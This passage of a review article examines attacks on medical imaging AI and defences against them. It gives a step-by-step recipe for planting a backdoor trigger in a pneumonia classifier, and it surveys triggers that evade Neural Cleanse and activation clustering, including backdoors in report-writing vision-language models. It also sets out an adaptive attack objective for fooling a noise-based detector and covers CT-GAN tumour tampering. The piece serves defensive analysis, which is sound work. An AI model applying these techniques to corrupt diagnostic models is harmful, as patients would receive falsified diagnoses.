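The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.64. The formula comes from the worst case, a model whose boundary between the two answers is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the attack. For that model, an alteration of length d lowers the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half exactly when d = R. With any other boundary, the share falls by the same amount or less. For a model with more than two answers, *Position* (2025) gives a version that also uses the runner-up's share q: R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) −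 Φ⁻¹(q)).

The program can only estimate p by sampling, so it uses a cautiously low value. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and co-workers used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying 50,000 images took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image.

For a scan with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of σ = 0.25 and a lower estimate of p = 0.95 give a certified radius of R = 0.25 × 1.64 = 0.41. The attacks described so far change every pixel a little, and changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by r gives a total change of length 224 × r. The certificate therefore covers a change of up to r = 0.41/224 = 0.0018 per pixel, less than half a grey level out of 255. A change of one full grey level, which brought the three medical models of Ma and colleagues below 1 per cent accuracy, has a length of 0.88, more than twice the certified radius. For a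 three-dimensional scan of 157 million values, the certified change per value is about an eighth of the smallest step that a 12-bit file can store.

More noise would enlarge the radius, but the model still has to classify the noisy scan. A σ of 0.25 is already about 64 grey levels. Even with p = 0.99, certifying r = 4/255 on the 224 × 224 image would require a σ of 1.5, which is more than the full range from black to white.

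The proof also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is right, so a wrong diagnosis can be certified too. It does not cover the model's confidence either, as Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalCErt*. They propose a bound on how far an attack can pull a model's stated confidence away from its real accuracy, and they tested it at R = 0.1, an even smaller radius than the one above. In tests with vision transformers, the bound held for 90 to 99 per cent of confidence ranges on data similar to the data used to set it. The bound is a useful estimate but not strictly a proof, because the method uses the slope of the confidence at the scan itself instead of the steepest slope nearby.

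An adversarial patch changes a few pixels by a lot, so the length of the change far exceeds any radius that smoothing can certify. A variant of smoothing handles patches by having the model classify one vertical strip of the image at a time, at every possible position, and taking a vote. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 22 pixels wide can touch at most 40 of the 224 strips that are 19 pixels wide. Each corrupted strip can move one vote from the winner to a rival, so the answer stands if the winner leads by more than 80 votes.

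*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) cleans the image before this vote with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with a value typical of its neighbours. On ImageNet photographs with four patches, each covering 1 per cent of the image, the system classified 46.3 per cent correctly, against 31.2 per cent for the best rival. The patches were always in the corners, but a real attacker could place them elsewhere. On a chest X-ray, an ordinary transformer mistook a pacemaker for a lung mass in 74 per cent of trials, while Filtered-ViT did so in 36 per cent. This suggests better tolerance of everyday clutter in scans, but Khanal and colleagues did not attack the medical models.

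### Five defences against an informed attacker

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) at Ben-Gurion University rebuilt five defences that others had published for medical images. They first repeated each defence's original test and got results similar to its designers', then ran an adaptive attack against it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

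| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activity inside the network | Chest X-rays | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Average of several networks | Lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Built-in noise remover | Chest X-rays | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Extra layers that resist small changes | Chest X-rays | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
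| Adversarial training plus a detector | Chest X-rays | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial training plus a detector | Retinal scans | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

The first detector learns what the network's last hidden layer normally produces for clean scans and flags anything far from it. Levy and colleagues added the distance from that normal activity to the attack's loss, so that PGD-style steps fooled the classifier while keeping the activity ordinary. They defeated the averaged networks with a simpler attack, which computed a one-step FGSM change for each network and added the average of these changes to the scan. They attacked the noise remover without using the target's weights, by training their own copies with the same defence and transferring attacks from those copies to the target.

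The rows for the averaged networks and the extra layers deserve some caution. The original designs performed poorly on Levy and colleagues' data, so they used standard networks instead, and those two rows test the idea more than the exact product. Still, the pattern holds across all five rows, and Levy, Amit and Mirsky (2026) stand by it in a later version, *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*.

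The fifth column also shows why testing a defence against a fixed attack reveals so little about its robustness. Each attack a researcher tries sets an upper limit on how well the defence holds up against the best attacker. The first detector's score of 90.4 was accurate, but it only measured how well the detector caught an attack designed without knowledge of it. Adding one term to the attack's loss lowered the limit to 4.

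### A detector that adds noise

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) presents a detector that needs no training. It adds light random noise to a scan and checks whether the model's score moves. The noise disrupts an attack's coordinated pixel changes, so an altered scan's score tends to move back towards the true answer, while a clean scan's score barely changes. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median, and flags the scan if the shift exceeds twice the standard deviation of the shifts seen on clean scans.

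Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested it with three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, using four standard attacks, three of them with r up to 0.01. On average it flagged 94.8 per cent of altered images and 3.0 per cent of clean ones. They conclude by citing "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", reasoning that an attack that survives noise is hard to make, but they did not try to make one.

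Their test favours the detector because each attack stopped as soon as the model's answer flipped. This leaves the altered image just across the decision boundary, where a little noise easily tips it back. Real attackers have no reason to stop there. When Finlayson and colleagues ran PGD in full, their models became completely confident in the wrong answer. The test also excluded attacks that failed to change the answer, but this matters less because a failed attack does no harm.

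For a fair test, the attacker would know the noise level and the threshold, and would look for a change δ within the pixel limit that maximises

average over η of [ L(f(x + δ + η; θ), y) − λ × |f(x + δ; θ) − f(x + δ + η; θ)| ]

where η is noise drawn the way the detector draws it. The first term pushes the noisy copies to the wrong answer as well. The second penalises any shift that the detector could notice, and λ sets the balance between them. The attack would use the whole pixel limit, take many small steps, restart from several random points and try several values of λ. Researchers would then count the scans that the model gets wrong and the detector passes, with a threshold set on other scans. This may well succeed. Averaging over random disturbances is an established technique, and it is how attackers make patches that work in any position. The smoothing formula offers no reassurance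 either, because noise this light certifies almost nothing at r = 0.01.

Even if the detector did hold up, a false alarm rate of 3 per cent would be high. If one scan in 10,000 had been altered, the hospital would get about 300 false alarms for each altered scan.

### What robustness costs

An experiment by Mouton and colleagues suggests why robust models lose accuracy. They altered each training image so that a network classified it as a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a specialist, the new collection would look like ordinary scans with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images still classified 59 per cent of unaltered tissue images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The invisible patterns that attackers exploit therefore carry real diagnostic information, and adversarial training trains the model not to use them.

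This lowered the scores of Mouton and colleagues' models on untouched images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Scores fell from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent for tissue classification, and from 82.9 to 72.6 per cent for retinal scans. The drop also occurs with everyday photographs. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models scored 50 to 84 per cent on untouched pictures, against 93.6 per cent for the standard reference model. Under AutoAttack at r = 4/255, the robust models scored 26 to 64 per cent.

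Robust models may not have to lose accuracy. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, a 2021 study of X-rays, found no significant difference in AUC between standard and robust models when the training collection was large. The robust models kept separate running averages for clean and altered images in the layers that rescale the network's signals, and the researchers think others lost accuracy because they mixed the two. They also checked the models on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. A company with hundreds of thousands of X-rays may therefore lose little accuracy by making its model robust, while a hospital with a few thousand images of a rarer condition has less reason to expect the same result.

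Whether robust training is worth a loss of 12 points depends on how often attacks happen. On the tissue task, the robust model gets about 12.5 fewer answers right per 100 untouched images and between 57 and 74 more per 100 attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 14 to 18 per cent of all images. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, although an attacker would choose the ones that matter most. It also leaves out the gain on images distorted without an attack. With added blur, noise or compression, the robust tissue model scored 45.8 per cent and the ordinary one 24.9, though Mouton and colleagues accept that training the ordinary model on such distortions could narrow the gap.

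An insurer that accepts image files from claimants might face attacks often enough to justify the loss. A hospital whose own scanners feed the model almost certainly doesn't, and it controls the path from scanner to model. Levy and colleagues advise such hospitals to focus on securing that path and having scanners sign each image, so that an attacker can't change a pixel unnoticed.

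## Can a model be corrupted while it is being trained?

An attacker who controls a small part of the training data can corrupt a model by planting a backdoor, an extra rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen diagnosis when a trigger appears on the scan. Signing scans at the scanner gives only partial protection, because the signature also covers any trigger that was physically in view when the scan was taken.

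### How the rule gets in

Suppose a developer is training a pneumonia classifier on 5,000 chest X-rays.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small white square in one corner.
2. The attacker pastes it onto 50 X-rays that show pneumonia and changes their labels to "healthy".
3. The developer trains the model in the usual way.
4. Months later, the attacker gets the trigger onto a new patient's X-ray, and the model calls it healthy.

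The developer's program unknowingly minimises two sums at once:

min_θ [ Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over clean scans + Σ L(f(T(x); θ), t) over poisoned scans ]

Here T(x) is a scan with the trigger added and t is the attacker's label. The trigger never appears on a clean scan, so the two sums barely conflict, and the network can learn both the attacker's rule and how to recognise pneumonia.

The false labels can expose the attack, since a radiologist who rechecked them would see pneumonia marked as healthy. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls this a dirty-label attack, as opposed to a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) dates clean-label attacks on deep networks to 2018, six years after some of the earliest formal work on poisoning. In that first version, the attacker subtly alters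 a healthy scan until the network's internal features for it match those of a chosen diseased scan. Training the model to call the altered scan healthy then leads it to classify the diseased scan as healthy too.

### What the imaging experiments found

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, hid the trigger in an image's overall tone. A standard mathematical transform splits any image into waves of light and dark, each with a strength and a position. Feng and colleagues took the strengths of the broadest waves from an unrelated photograph and mixed them into the medical image:

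A_new = 0.85 × A_image + 0.15 × A_trigger

One backdoor attack poisoned 10 per cent of a collection of skin images without moving any of the structures in them, and relabelled them all as one of the collection's eight diagnoses. At first, patterns from other photographs also set off the backdoor 83 per cent of the time. Adding such decoy patterns to a further 10 per cent of the training images, with correct labels, cut that to 7 per cent.

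The method also worked on software that outlines kidney tumours on CT. With 30 per cent of the data poisoned, the model labelled 71 per cent of tumour pixels as healthy kidney when the trigger was present.

Later attacks needed far fewer images. Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) attacked medical foundation models that match an image to written descriptions of each diagnosis. A hospital can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which adjusts a short string of numbers placed before each description without changing the rest of the model. In *BAPLe*, they trained a poisoned prompt together with a trigger, which combined a small patch with faint noise of up to 8/255 across the whole image. On tissue images, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with eight poisoned examples out of 288. They report this as 5 per cent poisoning, but it is 2.8 per cent.

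In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on four foundation models and six image collections, and it succeeded on 82 to 100 per cent of triggered images. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) used the simplest trigger, a white square of 3 × 3 pixels, on chest X-rays of 28 × 28 pixels. The table gives results from these experiments in per cent.

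| Experiment | Training images poisoned | Clean accuracy, normal model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, skin images | 10 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 99.5 |
| Tamang, chest X-rays | 1 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 98.9 |
| Khan and colleagues, colon tissue | 5 | 90.8 | 87.8 | 98.2 |
| Khan and colleagues, COVID-19 X-rays | 5 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 99.6 |
| Khan and colleagues, MIMIC X-rays | 5 | 58.5 | 47.2 | 99.1 |

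The last row is an exception, since a loss of 11 points might well alert a developer. Poisoning too many images can also expose an attack. When Tamang poisoned 10 per cent of the X-rays, average accuracy on clean ones fell to 75.6 per cent.

Models that write reports are vulnerable too. The trigger in *BadToken* (2025) was the letter "L" that marks the left side on many chest X-rays, and it made the model add a malicious diagnosis to its answer. In a small test, this worked on 49 of 50 images, and the backdoor also fired on one clean image. The trigger is clever because radiologists expect to see the letter. Technologists often place such markers on the detector by hand, so an attacker might be able to add this kind of trigger without access to any file.

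### Does a larger training set dilute the poison?

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue from a review of 41 studies that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough to corrupt a model, however large the training set. They put the typical success rate at 60 per cent or more. They reason that if a network sees each of 250 poisoned images in three to five passes through the data, it has 750 to 1,250 chances to learn the attacker's rule, no matter how many clean images it also sees.

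The reasoning fits the two sums above, because clean scans contain nothing that would contradict the rule. But most of the imaging evidence in the review comes from laboratory benchmarks of everyday pictures. The experiments in the table don't settle the question either, since none kept the number of poisoned images fixed while enlarging the collection. Tamang's 1 per cent was about 47 X-rays, which shows how small the number can be on an easy task. Suppliers should not offer the size of their training collection as a defence, even if it contains a million scans.

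### Why validation misses it

A hospital might test a model on 1,000 of its own X-rays, 200 with pneumonia and 800 without. If the model missed 20 cases of pneumonia and wrongly flagged 80 healthy patients, its accuracy would be 90 per cent. A backdoored version could make the same 100 errors, because none of the 1,000 X-rays contains the trigger. If the attacker put the trigger on all 200 pneumonia X-rays and it worked as often as Tamang's, the backdoored model would classify about 198 of them as healthy. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, would fall from 90 to about 1 per cent.

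Even if two of the test X-rays happened to carry the trigger, accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 points. That would be hard to notice, because chance alone moves the accuracy measured on 1,000 scans by about one point either way. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a patch of 3 × 3 pixels with 256 grey levels can take about 5 × 10²¹ forms, before counting the places where it could sit.

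### Ways in

Abtahi and colleagues built eight attack scenarios for health care, none based on a documented incident. They consider ordinary insiders the most feasible attackers, because radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators add to training data as part of their jobs.

Training data can also be corrupted in public collections. Researchers need training and a signed agreement to obtain MIMIC, a large set of chest X-rays and reports, but *X-Mark* (2026) warns that copies can still circulate outside the approved channels. A developer who downloads such a copy cannot be sure that the previous holder did not alter it.

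An attacker can poison training data by changing its labels, without altering any images. Publishers of the largest X-ray collections produced most of their labels by running a program on radiologists' written reports, because labeling hundreds of thousands of images by hand was impractical. Someone who can edit the reports, or who finds wording that the program misreads, can therefore change labels. Abtahi and colleagues describe a more elaborate hypothetical scheme in which 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics with scripted symptoms, costing 20,000 to 200,000 dollars in total. This scheme threatens models trained on written records more than imaging models, since recruits can lie about symptoms but can't easily fake a scan.

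The easiest way to corrupt a model during training may be through the public pretrained weights that most developers start from. Abtahi and colleagues cite work in which a backdoor planted during pretraining survived later training on new data. A poisoned prompt is even easier to distribute because it is a small file. Khan and colleagues found that prompts poisoned on one X-ray model, MedCLIP, remained almost fully effective on another, BioMedCLIP, though much less so in the other direction. Hanif and colleagues describe a dishonest service company that receives a few labelled scans from a hospital and returns a backdoored prompt.

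Some newer systems look up similar cases in a reference library before they answer. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack on that library, which needs no access to training.

### Checking the data

Provenance records list who supplied each scan and label, and when. A developer can also confirm that downloaded data or weights match what the publisher released by checking a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Neither method will reveal a dishonest publisher or an insider whose contribution is properly recorded. But after an attack is discovered, provenance records can help the developer identify which images to remove before retraining.

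A developer can also search the training set for images that produce unusual internal signals in the finished model. Tamang tested two established methods. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups according to these signals and flags the smaller group if it makes up no more than 35 per cent of the class. The spectral method finds the direction in which a class's signals vary most and scores each image by its distance from the average along that direction. On the X-rays with 1 per cent poisoning, clustering flagged 99.6 per cent of the poisoned images.

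Both methods failed on a collection of everyday pictures when Tamang poisoned 10 per cent of it, although the backdoor worked 97 per cent of the time. They probably failed because half of the target class was poisoned. Each class began with 5,000 images, and the attack moved another 5,000 into the target class. This put the smaller group well above the 35 per cent cut-off. It also placed the average midway between the clean and poisoned groups, which gave both similar scores. An attacker could aim for this deliberately, but a simple count would show that the target class had doubled in size.

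Subtler triggers are harder to counter. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes an attack called Adaptive Blend, whose triggers leave little trace in the network's internal signals. Khan and colleagues found that images carrying their trigger did not form a separate cluster either. Both detection methods also require the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished model rarely has.

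### Checking the model

Neural Cleanse, a widely used form of trigger search, examines the model itself. For each possible diagnosis, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that diagnosis for every image. A diagnosis that needs an unusually small patch is suspicious. The program measures this with an anomaly index, and a score above 2 indicates a likely backdoor. In tests by Feng and colleagues, a plain white patch scored 2.56, but their own trigger scored only 1.26 because it isn't a patch.

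The method also has a problem with two-way classifiers, which are common in medicine. The index divides each class's distance from the median patch size by 1.48 times the median of those distances. With two classes, both are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.48, or about 0.67, even if one class needs a patch of nine pixels and the other needs half the image. The developer would have to compare the patch sizes with those of a model known to be clean.

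A search for pixel patterns can't find every kind of backdoor trigger. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) used a contradiction between the question and the picture as the trigger, such as a question about a red curtain when the curtain is white.

Fine-pruning removes the parts of the network that respond little to clean images, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. When Feng and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the units in one layer, the white patch's success rate fell below 10 per cent, but their own trigger still worked more than 90 per cent of the time after they removed 80 per cent. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer, also gave mixed results. Chang and colleagues cite the Nwadike team's finding that such maps can expose a backdoor in a chest X-ray model, but Feng and colleagues' trigger,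 which slightly changes the whole image, left the maps looking normal.

For poisoned prompts, Khan and colleagues propose a repair called DePLe. It trains a new prompt on a few clean scans and pushes it away from the suspect one:

new prompt = the p that minimises [ error on clean scans − distance from the suspect prompt ]

This repair lowered the attack's success rate from 99.6 to 5.1 per cent on one X-ray model, but only from 100 to 54.4 per cent on another. Some of the remaining success must be ordinary misdiagnosis. The rest probably occurs because the trigger also works as an adversarial example, since the attacker calculated its noise against the same frozen model. Khan and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects the repair.

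### A dishonest hospital

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together and share model updates instead of scans, so nobody else can inspect a member's data. A central server averages the updates. Suppose four honest hospitals propose changing a weight by 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and a dishonest fifth proposes 5. The average is 1.08, so one member controls the result.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that resists outliers, such as the median. The median of the five numbers is 0.11, close to what the honest hospitals proposed. An attacker who expects this will propose 0.12 instead of 5. The median is still 0.11, compared with 0.105 for the honest four alone, and none of the five numbers stands out. Small shifts like this can add up over millions of weights and many rounds of training, much as small pixel changes do.

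Abtahi and colleagues judge robust aggregation inadequate against such attackers, based on earlier security research rather than tests with hospital data. Stricter filtering could also remove the data that the shared model most needs. Hospitals differ in their scanners and patients, so a children's hospital or a clinic that treats a rare disease may send updates that look as odd as an attacker's.

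## Can a scan be altered so that doctors are deceived too, and how could a hospital tell?

An attacker can add a tumour to a real scan, or remove one, convincingly enough that experienced radiologists misdiagnose the patient. This tampering changes what the picture shows, unlike the invisible pixel changes that fool only a model. Radiologists catch some fakes once someone warns them, but they also begin to doubt genuine scans. A hospital can prove that a file has changed if the scanner signed it with a secret key, though few scanners do.

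### Adding and removing lung cancer

CT-GAN, the tampering program that Mirsky and colleagues built, is named after the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training uses the discriminator's output to make the generator's fakes more realistic.

CT-GAN doesn't generate a whole scan. It cuts a small cube out of the lung, blanks the middle, and has the generator fill the gap so that the new tissue fits its surroundings. The cube is 32 values wide on each side and the gap is 16, so the generator invents an eighth of the cube and works from the rest. In outline, training solves

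min_G max_D average of [ log D(x*, x) + log(1 − D(x*, G(x*))) ]

Here x is a real cube, x* is the same cube with its middle blanked, and G(x*) is the generator's completed version. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a cube is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the expression and the generator to decrease it.

The team trained two such pairs on a free public collection of 888 chest CTs. One pair trained only on cubes containing nodules (small, round growths) 10 to 16 millimetres across, so its generator learned to fill any gap with a large nodule. The collection had 169 suitable examples, which the team expanded to 11,323 by flipping, shifting and rotating them. The other pair trained on cubes containing at most a harmless speck under 3 millimetres across, so its generator learned to fill the gap with nearly clean lung. Each pair took 26 hours to train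 on one graphics card.

After filling the gap, the program rescales the cube to match the scan. This blurs the cube slightly, so the program adds grain like that of the surrounding lung and blends the edges. The process takes milliseconds and requires no manual editing, so malicious software could alter a scan on its way from the scanner to the radiologist's screen.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans, of which 70 were altered and 30 authentic. In the first trial they diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any were altered. Of these, 30 had cancer added, 30 had cancer removed, 10 were healthy and 10 showed real cancer. In the second trial the researchers explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the altered scans among 20, five of each type. A lung cancer screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 also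 read the scans.

| Altered scans misdiagnosed | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before the warning | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 60% | 87% |
| Screening model | 100% | 87% |

The radiologists made almost no mistakes on the authentic scans in the first trial, so the alterations caused the errors. They thought that about a third of the patients whose scans had cancer added needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of these patients needed follow-up. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, some noise near one of the removed tumours.

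Mirsky and colleagues also give a second set of figures, 99.2 and 95.8 per cent before the warning and 70 and 90 per cent after it. These are consistent with averages that count the model as a fourth reader. After the warning, for example, the radiologists made 9 errors in 15 readings of one type of alteration, or 60 per cent, and adding 5 errors by the model gives 14 in 20, or 70 per cent. The detailed counts for removals in the first trial are a little lower, with 81 of the radiologists' 90 readings wrong and 26 of the model's 30, although they write that the model was fooled every time. These discrepancies do not change the conclusion about unwarned readers.

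The effect of the warning is less certain. With only 15 readings, an error rate of 60 per cent could reflect a true rate from about 36 to 80 per cent. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added tumours as fake, which suggests that training might help. But the radiologists also called authentic scans fake and had little confidence in their answers, so a doctor might well not report a suspicion.

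For comparison, the researchers also tested a cruder method of adding tumours, in which a program pasted nodules from real scans into ten healthy ones. It did much worse. One of the radiologists, who knew to look for fakes, spotted all ten because the pasted tissue cut through airways and its grain did not match. The radiologist also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

An attacker would also have to reach the scans. Mirsky and colleagues tested this by scanning a medical dummy in a working hospital, where they had hidden the device with the hospital's permission. The scanner sent the images without effective encryption, so the device could read them and was in a position to change them. The supplier of the hospital's PACS, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, said its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". The researchers showed that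 the two halves of the attack work, but they did not alter any patient's scan or run the attack from end to end in a hospital.

### Mammograms and generated X-rays

Tampering is in one way harder for a radiologist to spot in a mammogram, because it is a single flat image with no neighbouring slices to compare. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained a diagnostic model on images from 80 per cent of the patients, then used two GAN generators to insert cancerous tissue into the healthy test images and remove it from the others.

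The model had classified 363 test images correctly, but it got 251 of them (69.1 per cent) wrong after they were altered. Removing cancer fooled it on 42 of 44 images, and inserting cancer fooled it on 209 of 319. The model was not strong, since it had found only 44 of the 74 real cancers. The generators' discriminator had nearly the same design as the model, which may have helped the attack.

Five breast radiologists then sorted real images from fakes without making a diagnosis. They first sorted 436 images, half of them fake. They then studied 100 real images, each shown with its altered version and the difference between the two, before sorting another 440 images. The table gives the share of real and fake images that they identified correctly.

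| Reader's experience | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues saw promise in the training, particularly for the more experienced readers, but the five readers' average overall accuracy was 64 per cent both before and after it. Some readers became more suspicious of every image, and the least experienced became worse at spotting fakes. The altered images were much smaller than the originals. Two readers also judged a set of even smaller images and found those fakes less convincing overall, so full-size fakes might be harder to spot.

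Public image generators have since let people who could not train a GAN make fakes. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published an experiment on such fakes in its journal *Radiology* in March 2026. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them authentic. One set included ChatGPT fakes of various parts of the body, and the other included fake chest X-rays from RoentGen, a generator built at Stanford for that purpose.

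The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing what the study was about. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41 per cent of the readers (a figure that matches seven of the 17) identified AI-generated images. Once the radiologists knew the set contained fakes, they told real images from fake ones with a mean accuracy of 75 per cent, ranging from 58 to 92 per cent. On the RoentGen set they scored between 62 and 78 per cent. Years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than others.

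Four general-purpose chatbots had the same difficulty, scoring 57 to 85 per cent on the ChatGPT images. Even GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, did not recognise all of them. The lead researcher, Mickael Tordjman, said the fakes often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very clean fractures. The radiologists diagnosed the fakes as accurately as the real images, about 92 per cent of the time, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal.

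Fakes from newer image generators seem harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used image models from OpenAI and Google to make chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. Four radiologists detected 45.0 per cent of the fakes and correctly accepted 92.4 per cent of the real images. When the OpenAI model started from a real, healthy X-ray of a person of the same sex and similar age, the radiologists detected only 30.2 per cent of the fakes. An attacker inside a hospital could start from the patient's own X-ray, which would also preserve anatomy that a doctor could compare with earlier images.

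The radiologists wrongly called 7.6 per cent of the real X-rays fake. At that rate, a department that reads 500 genuine X-rays a day would wrongly flag 38 of them and still miss most of the fakes.

A generated X-ray is most useful for deceiving people outside the hospital. Tordjman gave the example of a lawsuit over a fracture that never happened. Altering a particular patient's scan now takes little more skill than generating a fake one. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image editors that follow written instructions can add lesions to real scans or remove them, and presents a collection of such edits covering 19 diseases.

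### Proving that a file has changed

A hospital can also check the file instead of the picture, using the same kind of cryptographic hash that developers use to check downloads. A common one, SHA-256, turns a scan of any size into 256 bits. Altering one value in a CT changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a scan without changing its hash.

However, the method for calculating a hash is public, so an attacker who can rewrite a scan can also replace a hash stored beside it, and the check will pass. A separate log of hashes that the attacker can't reach would reveal changes made after a scan's hash was logged, but not those made before.

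A keyed code, also called a message authentication code, mixes a secret key k into the calculation:

t = MAC(k, scan)

Without k, an attacker cannot calculate the code that matches an altered scan. But every computer that checks the code also needs k. If the scanner, the PACS and fifty viewing workstations share k, an attacker who breaks into any of them can forge codes for every scan in the hospital.

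A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The scanner keeps a private key for signing and publishes a second key that anyone can use for checking. In RSA, the method that DICOM's signatures use, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a number d. If h is the hash of the scan, the scanner calculates the signature s, and the viewer checks it, as follows:

s = h^d mod n,  and the signature is valid if s^e mod n = h

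"Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a scan with hash 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The viewer calculates 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches. If an attacker alters the scan so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, and the viewer reports a mismatch. The altered scan would need the signature 5⁷ mod 33 = 14, but calculating that requires d. Finding d from the public key requires splitting n into its prime factors. This is easy for 33, but ordinary computers have no practical way to do it for the numbers used in real systems, which have over 600 digits.

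### Signatures in DICOM and their use

DICOM has provided for signatures since 2001, according to the 2020 review *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*. The file contains both the signature and a certificate that ties the public key to a named owner. Any system that receives the scan can check the signature.

NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), an edition of the standard's security section, describes a signature that the scanner makes when it creates an image. It calls this a "lifetime data integrity check", meant to show that nobody has altered the pixels since. The signature must cover the pixel data, equipment details and examination identifiers, among other fields, but it need not cover the patient's name. A manufacturer may sign extra fields, and would need to sign the name to expose an attacker who attaches a genuine scan to the wrong patient. However, staff who corrected a misspelled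 name would then break the signature.

DICOM also lets a technician or doctor add a signature in their own name after identifying themselves with a login or smart card, as NEMA explains. RSNA recommends a similar safeguard against fake X-rays, a signature linked to the technologist and added automatically when the image is captured.

The current edition, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), leaves each hospital to decide how to issue and check certificates. It still allows two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, though it includes a note that MD5's inventors advise against using it. Researchers can build two different files that share an MD5 hash. This could help a dishonest person who prepares both versions before anyone signs, but it doesn't let an attacker match the hash of an existing scan, which is much harder. A hospital that buys signing equipment should therefore insist on SHA-256 or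 stronger.

Scanners are not required to digitally sign images, and few do. Mirsky and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had never seen a PACS use digital signatures, although some suppliers offered them. A year later, *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* described scanners that could sign as very rare. In Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack*, an interview about a review of DICOM hacking, a specialist said that manufacturers never implemented many of DICOM's security features because they thought images were already safe. These are experts' impressions rather than device counts, and they are several years old, but RSNA was still recommending signatures as a future safeguard in 2026.

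According to the 2020 review, hospitals don't ask for signatures because most of their other equipment can't use them, and manufacturers don't build them in because hospitals don't ask. Hospitals also lack a workable system for managing keys. Every scanner needs its own private key and certificate, every viewer needs to know which certificates to trust, and someone has to renew the certificates before they expire. The review found no accepted standard for doing this in a PACS. A 2007 article on cancer trials, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results*, had already named the lack of such a system as the main obstacle.

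A hospital can add signatures to an old scanner by placing a small computer next to it that signs each image on its way to the PACS. This protects the scan from that point on, but an attacker who reaches the link between the scanner and the computer can still change the image before it is signed.

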